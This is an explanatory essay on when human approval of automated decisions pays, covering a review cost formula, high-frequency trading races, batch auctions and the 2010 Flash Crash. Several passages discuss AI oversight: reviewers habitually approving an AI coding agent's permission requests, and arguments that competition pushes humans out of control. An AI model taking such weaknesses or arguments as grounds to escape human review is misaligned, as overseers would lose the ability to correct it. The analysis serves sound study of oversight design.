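# Markets where human approval is too slow: trading, advertising, payments and cyber defence

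## What a human approval step costs when time matters

In some markets, firms let software act without human approval. A trading firm's computers send orders to a stock exchange, and an advertising platform's software bids for space on a web page while the page loads. A bank's software accepts or declines a card at the till, and a security program disconnects an infected computer from the office network. People design these systems and are responsible for the results, but they rarely approve individual orders, bids, payments or disconnections.

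The usual explanation for automating these decisions is that they would no longer be worth making by the time a person had reviewed them. A less often discussed explanation is that human review is expensive. A firm that makes millions of small decisions a day could not afford to have someone check each one, even if every customer were happy to wait. Anyone who wants to keep people in charge of such decisions needs to know which explanation applies, so they can tell whether to allow more time for review or make it cheaper.

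An approval step holds an action until a person approves it. The loss from waiting depends first on how long the person takes compared with how long the opportunity lasts.

### How long people and machines take

Latency is the time between an event and the response to it. Human latency has a lower limit, which psychologists have measured many times, and a quarter of a second is a fair round figure for it. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) asked 1,469 adults in New Zealand to press a mouse button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The average response took 231 milliseconds (thousandths of a second), or 213 after subtracting the delays of the monitor and the mouse. They estimated that noticing the target took 131 milliseconds. The other large studies they list report averages from 233 to nearly 400 milliseconds, though slower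 equipment may explain part of that spread.

That is the time for one signal and one button, with nothing to decide. Each added alternative slows people further, though by less than the one before. For harder tasks, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) reports that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and that in many activities people need at least a full second to notice a cue and physically act on it.

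An ordinary review takes minutes, because someone has to open a file, compare the payment with the customer's history and perhaps phone the customer. If the decision goes to another department or a committee, it takes hours or days.

Machines work much faster than people. Johnson and colleagues describe a chip, new in 2012, that prepared a trade in 740 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). At that rate it could prepare about 300,000 trades in the time a person takes to press a button. They also mention a transatlantic cable meant to save traders 5 milliseconds, and they found share prices that crashed and recovered in far less than a second. One of these crashes lasted 25 milliseconds, about a tenth of the time a person needs to react at all.

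### Where a person can stand

Requiring approval before an action is only one way to involve a person. In 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published interim advice on AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the advice distinguishes systems with a human "in the loop", who approves actions before they occur, from those with a human "on the loop", who monitors and can intervene. Systems with a human "out of the loop" run without review.

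"In the loop" refers to the approval step. "On the loop" means supervision with a veto, where the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. "Out of the loop" is a less helpful label because it covers two different situations. A system may run with no human judgement behind its individual actions, or it may run within limits on price, size, spending or scope that people set in advance and a machine enforces. For example, when people at a bank cap online transfers at some sum, they decide in advance about every transfer above the cap.

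An approval step delays every action while a person reviews it, including the great majority that are fine. A veto doesn't delay the good actions, but the bad ones continue until somebody notices, works out what is happening and reaches the control. Suppose a faulty program sends 1,000 wrong orders a second and its supervisor takes 30 seconds to stop it. That is a fast response for a person, but the program will have sent 30,000 wrong orders by then.

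Thirty seconds may also be optimistic. *RSA 2026 The Agent Revolution Is Already Here* gives early results from a poll by ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure computer systems. In the poll, 56 percent of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. A further 32 percent believed they could do it within an hour, which is still a long time for faulty software to keep running, and 7 percent expected to need longer. These are estimates rather than results from timed drills, so the actual times could be shorter or longer.

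Checking a pre-set limit takes almost no time, since the machine only compares two numbers or checks a list. But the limit covers only what somebody foresaw and could write down, so an order can be within the size and price limits and still be a mistake.

Official guidance tends to recommend several controls together. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by cyber agencies from several governments, lists monitoring and interruption while a task runs, mandatory human approval at decision points, and "auditing and reversibility" once the task is over. It also warns that agents can outpace the people monitoring them. Reversibility, meaning how fully and cheaply someone can undo an action, matters as much as speed. A firm has little reason to delay an action for approval if it can correct an error the next morning for a few dollars.

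### Race, deadline and spreading harm

The harm done by delay depends on the kind of time pressure. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 1991) treats the value of an action as something that can fall while the decision-maker is still thinking. Further thought gives a better estimate of the situation, but the benefit of acting shrinks in the meantime. As it shrinks, the decision-maker needs to be more confident before the action is worth taking. Someone who keeps thinking can therefore end up better informed but with less reason to act.

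*Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) calls the loss from waiting the "expected cost of delayed action" and gives standard shapes for it. One is a deadline, where delay does little or no harm up to some point and a great deal after it. A market has a deadline when a system stops waiting after a fixed interval, regardless of who else is competing, as in an online advertising auction. A bid that arrives just before the cut-off is as good as an early one, but it is worth nothing if it arrives just after.

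Another pattern is urgency, where losses rise steadily with delay. In these markets, this happens when harm spreads until someone acts. An intruder in a company's network copies more files every minute, and a computer worm spreads faster as each infected machine infects others. A late response is still worthwhile because it saves whatever remains. But the early minutes can be the most damaging, which is why Francis deSousa of Google Cloud, a company that sells security services, called a human in the loop "just too slow" against attacks by AI agents (Witts, 2026, *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try*).

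In a race, the first to act takes the prize and a slightly slower rival gets nothing. The standard example is high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second. A race is like a deadline, except that rivals set the cut-off and nobody knows beforehand when it will fall. Each firm that gets faster leaves the others less time to act, so a firm that was fast enough to win last year can be too slow this year.

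How much a rule can help depends on the kind of time pressure. Whoever runs an auction with a deadline can lengthen the deadline. In a race, a firm that adds an approval step on its own loses to those that don't, but much of that loss would disappear if all its rivals had to wait for a person as well. Defenders trying to stop an attack from spreading have no such option, because the attacker won't agree to wait.

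### A test for when review pays

A short inequality puts these pieces together. Reviewing an action before it happens pays when

p × q × L > c + D(r)

Here p is the chance that the action is wrong, q is the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches, and L is the loss avoided by catching one. Their product is the average saving from review per action. On the other side, c is the cost of the reviewer's time, and D(r) is the value lost by waiting r seconds, averaged over all the actions under review. When there is a deadline, D(r) is zero until the cut-off and then jumps. When harm is spreading, D(r) rises with r. In a race, it is roughly the value of the prize multiplied by the chance that a rival moves within r seconds.

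Two invented examples show how the test works. The first is a $60 card purchase with a 0.1 percent chance of fraud and a reviewer who catches 80 percent of frauds. Review saves an average of 0.001 × 0.8 × $60, or just under 5 cents. A reviewer who costs $30 an hour and spends one minute on the purchase costs 50 cents, so review costs about ten times what it saves, even before counting D(r), the cost of delay.

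For a transfer of $200,000 with the same p and q, review saves $160. That would pay for well over an hour of the reviewer's time, so review is worthwhile as long as the delay does little damage. If the transfer is one side of a deal that will expire in half a second, D(r) might be thousands of dollars, and review again costs more than it saves, this time because of latency.

Labour cost and latency are separate causes, and either one alone can rule out human review. If a check cost one cent, reviewing the card purchase would be worth the money, but the deal would still vanish before anyone could review it. An extra hour would leave time to review the deal, but reviewing the card purchase would still cost too much.

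The test also shows why firms can usually review selectively. At these rates, and if waiting costs nothing, one minute of review breaks even on a payment of $625. For the $60 purchase, it breaks even once the chance of fraud reaches about 1 percent. Software can pick out the large or suspicious cases and send only those to people. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a similar approach for AI agents, with agreement among several agents for moderate-stakes actions and additional human approval for high-stakes ones.

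### What the test leaves out

An average can hide a lot, and this one hides at least four things.

Reviewers also produce false positives, which are legitimate actions that a person or program wrongly flags or blocks. When errors are rare, false positives far outnumber the errors caught. At the fraud rate above, one purchase in 1,000 is fraudulent. A reviewer who wrongly stops 1 percent of the honest purchases annoys about ten customers for each fraud, and still misses one fraud in five. A fuller version of the test would add the cost of those ten false positives to the right-hand side.

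L includes only the firm's own losses, so it leaves out any harm to others, such as another investor or a patient, that the firm never has to pay for. The test is therefore a reasonable guide to what a profit-seeking firm will do, but not to what it should do. Liability rules and fines work partly by increasing L.

The inequality treats each action as a separate risk, but a software fault can repeat the same wrong action thousands of times before anyone intervenes. The average loss per action is then a poor measure, because the total loss over the whole run may be large enough to bankrupt the firm. Vetoes and pre-set limits are most useful against such runs, in cases where approving each action would never have passed the test.

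Finally, q varies even for a single reviewer, because people who approve requests all day start approving by habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission requests from Claude Code, an AI system that writes and runs software and used to ask before running many commands. Most of the commands were presumably harmless, so that figure proves little. But Anthropic also had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers and slip one clearly dangerous command into each tester's session. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command came early in a session and about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more other requests.

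With a catch rate of 13.6 percent instead of the invented 80 percent, the saving on the $200,000 transfer falls from $160 to about $27. At 5 percent, it is $10. Bank staff who review large transfers may well do much better than software testers clicking through prompts in a practice environment. Still, anyone who defends an approval step by assuming that reviewers are attentive should have to show that they are.

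In the same experiment, an automated check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 that it had let through, about half a percent of all the dangerous commands. A firm with a good automated check should therefore ask how much a human reviewer adds, though people may still be useful as reviewers. Anthropic also found that users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code asked them to approve, against 3 percent of individual requests. The two figures do not measure the same thing, because rejecting a plan often just means wanting something different, but they do suggest that people engage more when the questions are fewer and bigger.

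### Does competition push people out?

Hardly anyone thinks a person should approve each high-frequency trade. Writers on AI disagree about whether the pressure to remove human approval extends to other areas.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that there will always be pressure to take people out of automated systems. The essay responds to a proposal to keep AI safe by confining it to advice ("tool AI") and leaving all action to people. Gwern's economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, which says that the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the time the other parts take. If a human overseer accounts for half of a trading system's latency, even infinitely fast software can only double the system's speed. When the machine takes 740 nanoseconds and the human takes a quarter of a second, almost all the remaining gain would come from removing the human.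 Gwern also argues that the person may make results worse. In "advanced chess", where people played with computer help, the humans at first contributed a good deal, but from around 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, decided more and more of the games. Gwern accepts that law, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing together "may slow or stop the adoption" of autonomous systems, even though the pressure remains.

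Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, accepts the point about speed but denies that it applies to all decisions. Drexler expects advanced AI to arrive as a collection of services, each with a bounded task, and separates tactical decisions from strategic ones. In tactical work such as missile guidance and financial trading, the need for speed favours direct control by AI. Strategic decisions have higher stakes, less urgency and often unclear criteria, so people have both the time and a reason to make them. People can still draw on the AI's competence, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. A strategy chosen slowly can also provide for a fast response. American nuclear strategy, for example, took decades of planning and revision, and it provides for a very swift counterstrike. In the terms of the test, Drexler claims that L is large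 and D(r) is small at the top of an organisation. I largely agree with that as a description of boardrooms today.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) doubt that this authority would last. They argue that economies serve human interests largely because they depend on human work and judgement, and that this dependence weakens as AI replaces both. Once AI systems make better and faster decisions about investment and supply chains, companies that keep strict human oversight would probably fall behind those that hand over control, and might be unable to compete at all. Close supervision might not help, because the work would be too fast, large and complex for people to follow. They also doubt that regulation would prevent this, since firms that profit from AI can use the money to influence regulators. In the terms of the test, better AI lowers p, so review saves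 less even if the reviewer is just as good, and faster rivals raise D(r).

This is a forecast, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises it and similar accounts for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. The objection weakens the claim about whole economies, but it matters less in any single market, where the mechanism only requires software good enough to beat a firm that waits for people.

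Much of the disagreement is about decisions that are neither tactical nor strategic. An insurer, for example, usually has hours or days to settle a claim, so time pressure doesn't force it to remove people from the decision. There are too many claims for senior people to consider, though, and each matters much more to the claimant than to the insurer. Drexler expects people to stay in control where stakes are high and urgency is low, but here the high stakes belong to someone outside the firm. Whether a person still reads the claim depends on what the reading costs and who pays for a mistake. If insurers stop having people read claims anyway, the outcome that Gwern and Kulveit and colleagues predict will have happened without a race.

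## Stock and futures trading: the race to be first

Most stock and futures exchanges match buyers with sellers by computer. For each share or futures contract (an agreement to trade something later at a price fixed now), the exchange keeps an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet.

Traders add to the book by sending limit orders, which state a quantity, a price and whether the sender wants to buy or sell. Suppose the book holds an offer to sell at £10.01. If an order arrives to buy at £10.01 or more, the exchange makes the trade at £10.01, the price of the waiting order. An order to buy at £10.00 has no matching seller, so it joins the book, and its owner can cancel it at any time. When several waiting orders could fill a new one, the exchange uses the one with the best price first and, among orders at the same price, the oldest. Traders call this price-time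 priority. The book is "continuous" because the exchange deals with each message as it arrives, one at a time, all day.

Many of the waiting orders belong to market makers, firms that offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one so that investors can trade immediately. The gap between the two prices, called the spread, is the market maker's pay and part of what trading costs everyone else.

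Exchanges used similar rules when people shouted orders across a trading floor, but computers can tell which of two orders came a microsecond (a millionth of a second) earlier, which nobody on the floor could do. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argue that the race for speed is a symptom of this market design, and that exchanges could end it by treating time differently.

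### How a quote goes stale

A race begins with news that everyone can see. For example, futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, trade in Chicago, and a fund that tracks the same index trades in New York. When the Chicago price jumps, the New York price should too, but market makers in New York take a few milliseconds to change their quotes. In that time, fast traders send orders to trade against the stale quotes, which is known as sniping, while the market makers send messages to cancel them. The exchange acts on whichever message arrives first.

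Profiting in this way is called latency arbitrage. It requires no private information or clever forecasting. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) cites an estimate by Budish and colleagues that this one trade, between Chicago futures and the New York fund, was worth about $75 million a year.

Suppose a market maker offers 1,000 shares at £10.01, and then news arrives that makes each share worth £10.04. Anyone who buys at the old price gains 3 pence a share, or £30. Four other firms have equipment just as fast as the market maker's. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer at almost the same moment as the other four send orders to buy, and chance decides whose message arrives first. The market maker cancels in time once in five attempts on average, so it expects to lose £24 each time this happens, while each of the other four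 expects to gain £6.

The market maker has to recover that £24 through its spread. It also has to earn the £6 it could have made by sniping someone else's quotes, or it would do that instead, so it needs £30 in all. If it makes 60 ordinary trades of 1,000 shares between one such piece of news and the next, it must charge an extra 50 pence on each, and investors who had no part in the race end up paying the whole £30 prize.

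### Why more competition does not help

In most markets, new competitors drive profits down by offering better prices. A sniper can't do this, because the stale quote has a fixed price and goes to whoever arrives first. If five more equally fast firms join the example, the market maker cancels in time only once in ten attempts and expects to lose £27. It still needs £30, to cover that loss and the £3 it could now expect to earn by sniping instead. The size of the prize depends on how far the price moved and how many shares were on offer, not on how many firms compete for it.

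Firms can improve their chances only by getting faster. Imagine two firms that split £10 million a year in sniping profits equally. A faster connection costs £3 million a year and wins every race against a slower rival. If one firm buys it, that firm makes £7 million and the other makes nothing. If both buy it, they split the profits as before and each keeps £2 million. Buying is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both buy, and each ends up £3 million worse off than if neither had. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026), a survey of how trading rules have changed, describes the speed race as this kind of prisoner's dilemma.

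The next improvement in speed then starts the contest again. In slides from the New York Fed's *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, Budish argues that the arms race does not compete these profits away, and that their size looks more like a constant. The speed a firm needs to collect them changes instead. Firms have paid for microwave links, undersea cables and space next to the exchange's computers, and they have moved trading programs from software to purpose-built chips.

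A firm that added an approval step would be in the worst position. If the market maker in the example waited a quarter of a second for someone to approve each cancellation, it would lose the full £30 every time. It might still survive. In an extension of the model, Aquilina and colleagues show that slow firms can post quotes alongside fast ones and just break even, because the spread already covers the whole prize. The market maker in the example would also break even, earning £30 and losing £30, but it would have nothing left to pay the approver.

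### What failed orders revealed in London

For years, nobody could say how common these races were, because ordinary market data record only changes to the order book. If a trader tries to buy at a stale price and arrives too late, the order book doesn't change, so the attempt isn't recorded.

Aquilina and colleagues used the London Stock Exchange's message records to identify the traders who lost races. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to obtain every message about the 350 largest listed companies from 43 usable trading days between August and October 2015, about 2.2 billion in all. These included the exchange's replies to traders whose orders had expired unfilled or whose cancellations had come too late.

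The researchers counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price, on the same side of the market and at the same time, with at least one succeeding and one failing. They treated two messages as simultaneous if the second arrived too soon to be a reaction to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to answer a message, and the fastest firms needed at least 29 microseconds to respond to that answer. A second message that arrived before both steps could be completed must have been a response to something else, most likely the same news that prompted the first.

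By this measure, shares in the average company in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, and by 79 microseconds on average. A person takes 231 milliseconds to press a button, nearly 3,000 times as long as that average margin. In about 4 percent of races the later message won, because small random delays inside the exchange's computers changed the order.

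Races took up only 0.043 seconds of the trading day for the average FTSE 100 share, yet they accounted for about 22 percent of the value traded. Six firms had more than 80 percent of both the wins and the losses in these races, as expected if a few firms are about equally fast and chance decides which of them wins. About nine races in ten ended with a trade against the quote, and only one in ten with a cancellation. The top six firms did about 80 percent of the trading against quotes in races but had posted only about 42 percent of the quotes that were hit, so on balance they were taking money from slower firms.

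The average race was worth only about £2, but races added up to roughly £60 million a year in Britain. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the worldwide figure for shares at about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. They estimate that latency arbitrage costs investors about half a basis point (0.005 percent) of the value traded outside races, or about 50 pence on a £10,000 purchase. Spreads in the sample averaged just over 3 basis points, so ending latency arbitrage would make trading about 17 percent cheaper by this measure.

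The count of races is the strongest part of this evidence, because it rests on recorded attempts and failures. The global estimate is weaker. It assumes that the link between trading volume and race profits in London in 2015 holds in other countries, and it leaves out futures, bonds and currencies. The 17 percent figure assumes that market makers would pass on everything they saved. Aquilina and colleagues think ordinary households need not worry about the cost when they save for retirement, but half a basis point is a significant cost for a pension fund that trades billions of pounds of shares.

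### Automation still made trading cheaper

Aldridge's survey describes the early evidence on automated trading as largely favourable. It cites a 2011 study by Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, which found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quotes more informative. Another study it cites, from 2014, found that high-frequency traders tended to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary errors, which helps make prices more accurate.

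Aquilina and colleagues agree that the move to electronic markets clearly reduced the cost of trading, but add that most of the fall seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. The contest over microseconds came later, so most of the benefit probably came from replacing people with computers, and much less from making some computers slightly faster than others. The timing suggests this but doesn't prove it, because other things changed in those years too. In 2001, for example, American stock exchanges began quoting prices in cents instead of sixteenths of a dollar, which made narrower spreads possible.

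If that reading is right, an exchange could end the race and keep most of the savings, as long as it kept computerized trading. A rule that brought back human involvement in each trade would risk losing the savings as well.

### What is left for people, and for newer AI

People at trading firms make their decisions before and after trades. They choose which products to trade and how much money to risk. They write and test programs, decide whether a faster connection is worth the price, and set limits on the size and price of orders. They can also shut a system down when it goes wrong.

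Having people review individual trades would be hard to justify even if the delay did no harm. Aquilina and colleagues found that about 20 percent of races lost money, judged by the market price one second later. Suppose a losing race costs about £2, as much as the average race is worth. A perfect reviewer who stopped every loser would then save an average of 40 pence per race. At £20 an hour, a minute of that reviewer's time costs 33 pence, so a reviewer who caught fewer than about 83 percent of the losers would cost more than they saved. Nobody could reliably pick out losers that well, because it would require predicting the price a second ahead. The FTSE 100 alone had about 54,000 races a day, which would take 900 hours to review at one minute each.

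The race also affects automatic checks. Exchanges run risk checks on messages before they reach the order book, and a firm can run its own before sending an order. Each check takes some time, so a firm that checks more carefully than its rivals loses some races it would otherwise have won. A firm therefore has little reason to be more careful unless a rule binds every firm or a mistake would be ruinous.

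Newer AI is mostly too slow for the fastest trading. The quickest London firms needed 29 microseconds to respond, of which about 17 were their own reaction time and the rest came from a slower data feed. Even on fast hardware, a large language model needs about a millisecond to produce a fragment of a word, which is long enough for a dozen average races. Smaller trained models, with few enough calculations to fit on a chip, can run much closer to the speed of these races.

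A language model is more useful in the slower work around the trading loop, where it can read company reports, suggest strategies, and write or test the code that will later run without it. A person has time to approve this work, since a strategy that will run for months loses little from a day's review. The pressure to skip the review comes from labour cost, because a model that can draft a hundred strategies overnight produces far more than a small team can read. Drexler's division between tactical and strategic work fits trading well for now.

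Aldridge treats AI agents built on language models as a third wave of automation, after electronic order books and high-frequency trading. The examples in that part of the survey are mostly agents that search for, negotiate over and pay for goods and services, which is slower than racing to trade on an outdated quote. The survey also describes a 1993 laboratory experiment in which simulated traders bid at random, except that they could not trade at a loss. They captured nearly as much of the available gains from trade as human traders did. Aldridge concludes that a market's structure accounts for most of its efficiency, and that the rules will matter even more as opaque software does more of the trading.

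### Batch auctions

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then hold an auction, instead of handling orders one at a time. Traders can't see each other's orders during the interval. At the end, the exchange finds the price at which supply meets demand, and all trades happen at that price. If too many people want to trade at exactly that price, they share what is available, regardless of who was first.

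In the earlier example, the market maker has 1,000 shares on offer at £10.01 when the news arrives. With an auction every 100 milliseconds, it will usually have time to cancel the offer before the next auction. A sniper whose connection is 100 microseconds faster benefits from that speed only if the news arrives in a 100-microsecond window near the end of the interval, which happens about one time in a thousand.

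Even then, the sniper has to outbid the others. All four know the shares are worth £10.04, and a bid of £10.01 can no longer win by arriving first. They raise their bids until the price is close to £10.04. This competition drives down their profit, and the market maker sells at roughly the right price and loses almost nothing.

In a letter to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim gave another reason for batching orders. Continuous markets are designed as if computers and communications were infinitely fast, which the three consider a basic source of instability. Batching gives every computer time to finish its work. They also expected it to put more orders in the book, making very brief crashes less likely.

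The main objection to batch auctions is that prices go out of date between them. News that arrives just after one auction can't affect a trade until the next. Batch auctions come last in Aldridge's own model, which compares them with exchanges that have public order books and with "dark pools", which hide their order books. Part of the reason is that even a trader in a hurry has to wait half an interval on average. But with an auction every 100 milliseconds, that wait is a twentieth of a second, which few investors would notice.

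Aldridge also cites theoretical work by Du and Zhu, who found that when news arrives unpredictably, the best rate of trading is much higher than the rate at which news arrives. This is a good argument against holding an auction every minute, but it is less clear that it counts against holding ten a second.

Kuhle (2022), in *On Market Design and Latency Arbitrage*, objects that there is no need to slow the market. In Kuhle's model, the problem arises when an investor splits a large order between two exchanges and one half arrives first. A fast trader sees it and reaches the other exchange before the second half does. Kuhle would let investors specify the moment their orders take effect, and exchanges would keep the orders secret until then.

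Kuhle calculates that if an investor in Albany, New York, split orders between New York City and Chicago without specifying when they take effect, fast traders could exploit 96 percent of them. If the investor set the orders to take effect 150 milliseconds after sending, more than 99 percent would execute together. This fix would be cheap and optional for investors, but it would not help when news from outside the market, such as an interest rate decision, makes everyone's quotes stale at once.

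Europe has some batch auctions, but they are a poor test of the proposal because they run alongside continuous markets. When the European Securities and Markets Authority reviewed them in 2019, it found that 99.9 percent of the orders were tied to reference prices set elsewhere, so they can't show how well auctions would set prices on their own. *Emergent Behaviour in Financial Markets* (Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić, 2026) cites the trading venue OneChronos as part of a continuing shift towards auctions.

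Some of the resistance is commercial. Exchanges sell fast connections and space beside their computers, and they would sell less of both if they ended the race.

### Taiwan's change of course

Taiwan provides a better test, because its main stock exchange ran batch auctions for years before switching to continuous trading in 2020. Between 2010 and 2014, it shortened the interval between auctions from 25 seconds to 5.

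According to Aldridge's survey, a study of the first change found mixed effects on how efficiently prices reflected information, but better market quality overall at the shorter interval. A 2026 study of the second change found that shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade, were priced more efficiently, and rose in price. Pricing efficiency improved only marginally for the largest companies. Faster traders captured more of the benefits, and individual investors in smaller companies' shares lost more.

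Aldridge reads this as evidence that batching delays prices most in less actively traded shares, where information is scarce. That seems fair for 5-second auctions, but the evidence is much weaker for auctions every tenth of a second, which would happen fifty times as often. The findings on individual investors are roughly what Budish and colleagues would predict, since a continuous market brings back the reward for being first.

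### The 350-microsecond delay at IEX

The American exchange IEX, which became widely known through Michael Lewis's book *Flash Boys*, kept continuous trading but added a "speed bump" that delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds before it reaches the order book.

IEX's delay helps because the exchange can adjust some orders itself while traders' messages wait. The delay alone would not change who comes first, since it is the same for everyone. An investor can place a pegged order, whose price follows the best prices on other exchanges. When those prices move, IEX updates the pegged order without delay, so a sniper's message arrives too late to trade with it at the old price.

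This protects pegged orders and little else. A market maker with an ordinary quote at a fixed price has to send a cancellation, which waits the same 350 microseconds as the sniper's order, so the two still race as before. An exchange could let cancellations through at once and delay only the orders that would trade against a quote. Market makers would then win nearly every race, but they could also advertise attractive prices and withdraw them whenever someone tried to accept. Several exchanges have proposed speed bumps, including the London Metal Exchange and ICE Futures in 2019. Aquilina and colleagues found no broad agreement among regulators about which rules, if any, are appropriate.

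### Selling first place

An exchange can also sell the speed advantage that firms now buy from the makers of cables and chips. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (Capponi and Zhu, 2025) studies Arbitrum, a blockchain that does this. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions, and its traders race to exploit price differences much as stock traders do. Arbitrum collects transactions and later records them on a larger blockchain, Ethereum. A computer called the sequencer decides their order, and until April 2025 it took them first come, first served.

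Messages to the sequencer travel over public networks with random delays, so a faster connection helps less than it does in London. Traders instead send many copies of the same transaction and hope one arrives first. The failed copies cost a small fee and leave a public record, which makes the waste easy to measure.

Capponi and Zhu's model gives a simple formula for the waste. If N traders compete for a prize worth V and each copy costs C, the total number of copies they send is

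K = (N − 1)/N × V/C

Multiplying by C gives the total spending. Five traders together spend 80 percent of the prize on copies, and ten spend 90 percent. As on the stock exchange, more competitors don't make the prize smaller, but here they spend a larger share of it on copies.

On 17 April 2025, Arbitrum introduced Timeboost, which auctions an express lane to one trader every minute. The highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, and for the next minute everyone else's transactions wait an extra 200 milliseconds. Since the other traders have little chance of winning a close race, they have less reason to send copies of their transactions.

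To see whether this happened, Capponi and Zhu compared Arbitrum with four other blockchains from 17 February to 17 June 2025. They counted a transaction as repeated if an identical one had appeared within a two-second window. After the change, repeated transactions on Arbitrum fell by about 0.7 standard deviations (a measure of how much the daily figures usually vary) compared with the others. Combined revenue from failed copies and auction payments rose by about the same amount. A separate analysis of Arbitrum alone implies that repeated transactions fell by 36 to 44 percent, depending on which other factors it accounts for.

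The results fit the model and held when Capponi and Zhu changed the time windows. But Arbitrum was the only one of the five blockchains to adopt the auction, so anything else that changed there that spring could look like an effect of Timeboost. Some of the repeated transactions may also have been automatic retries rather than attempts to be first.

A more basic objection is that the auction doesn't remove the profit from being first. In the earlier example, a market maker with a stale quote would still lose money, and the auction would only change who received it. Less would be spent on wasted copies or cables, and more would go to the platform. The advantage could also become concentrated, since only one trader holds it at a time. Capponi and Zhu found that traders without priority failed more often in contested cases, and they cite another study in which use of the express lane became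 centralised. However, an exchange that earns money from the auction has a reason to adopt it, while it has no obvious reason to adopt batch auctions.

### Enough time for software, not for people

Some of these rules can end the race, or at least make it less wasteful, but they give a person almost no time to approve a trade. The IEX delay is about 1/660 of the average human reaction time. A batch auction held every tenth of a second would end before most people had noticed the news. Timeboost's 200-millisecond delay is the longest of the three, but it is still slightly shorter than the time a person needs to press a button when there is nothing to decide.

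Taiwan's old system, by contrast, left time for a person to act. Five seconds is enough to notice a price and click, and 25 seconds is enough for a quick judgement, though a proper review takes minutes. An exchange could go further and hold an auction only every ten minutes. Every firm on that exchange would have to wait, so none would lose a race by consulting a person. But the firms could also trade elsewhere. American shares trade on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues, according to Aquilina and colleagues. If the rest kept trading continuously, the slow exchange would probably take its prices from them, as the European auctions do.

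Timeboost does create one decision that a person could make, because bidding for each minute of priority stays open for 45 seconds, long enough to approve a bid. But with 1,440 auctions a day, most firms would probably set a maximum bid in advance and let software place the bids.

The same is likely to happen with any extra time a rule provides. When firms can no longer win by being first, they compete on price, and the advantage goes to whoever has the best estimate of what a share is worth. A tenth of a second is long enough to run much larger AI models than the fastest traders can use today, perhaps even a language model that gives a very short answer. Ending the speed race could therefore lead firms to use newer AI in individual trades long before people were involved in those trades again.

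## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5 percent in a few minutes and recovered most of the loss within half an hour, with no news to explain either move. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, lost about 1,000 points during the fall. Software did most of the trading, but during the crash many people had to decide whether their firms should keep trading.

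The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, investigated the crash together. Their staffs published a report on 30 September 2010. The timeline below follows that report, mostly as the trade publication FOW summarised it in *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. All times are Eastern.

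### A sale with one instruction

Investors were already nervous that day because they feared that a European government would default on its debts. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow was down about 2.5 percent. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index that trades only by computer, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. One contract was worth about $55,000. The order book held about $6 billion of offers to buy E-minis in the morning, but only $2.65 billion by early afternoon.

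At 2:32, a fund manager, widely reported to be Waddell & Reed, started selling 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. It owned a lot of shares and wanted protection in case they fell. It used an algorithm designed to sell, each minute, a number of contracts equal to 9 percent of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale took.

A rule like this is meant to keep a big seller inconspicuous by selling more when the market is busy and less when it is quiet. It works as long as high volume means there are plenty of buyers. That afternoon, high-frequency trading firms bought many of the fund's contracts, but these firms hold positions only briefly and soon resold the contracts, often to one another. Every resale added to the volume, and the algorithm responded by selling more.

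A simplified model shows how strong this feedback can get. Suppose other traders exchange B contracts a minute whatever the fund does, and each contract the fund sells changes hands m times within the minute before a long-term buyer keeps it. The fund's sales per minute, S, then settle at

S = 0.09 × B / (1 − 0.09 × m)

If B is 10,000 and every contract goes straight to a long-term buyer (m = 1), the algorithm sells about 990 contracts a minute. It sells about 1,960 a minute if each contract changes hands six times, and 9,000 if each changes hands ten times. If each changes hands more than about eleven times, sales keep growing until something else stops them.

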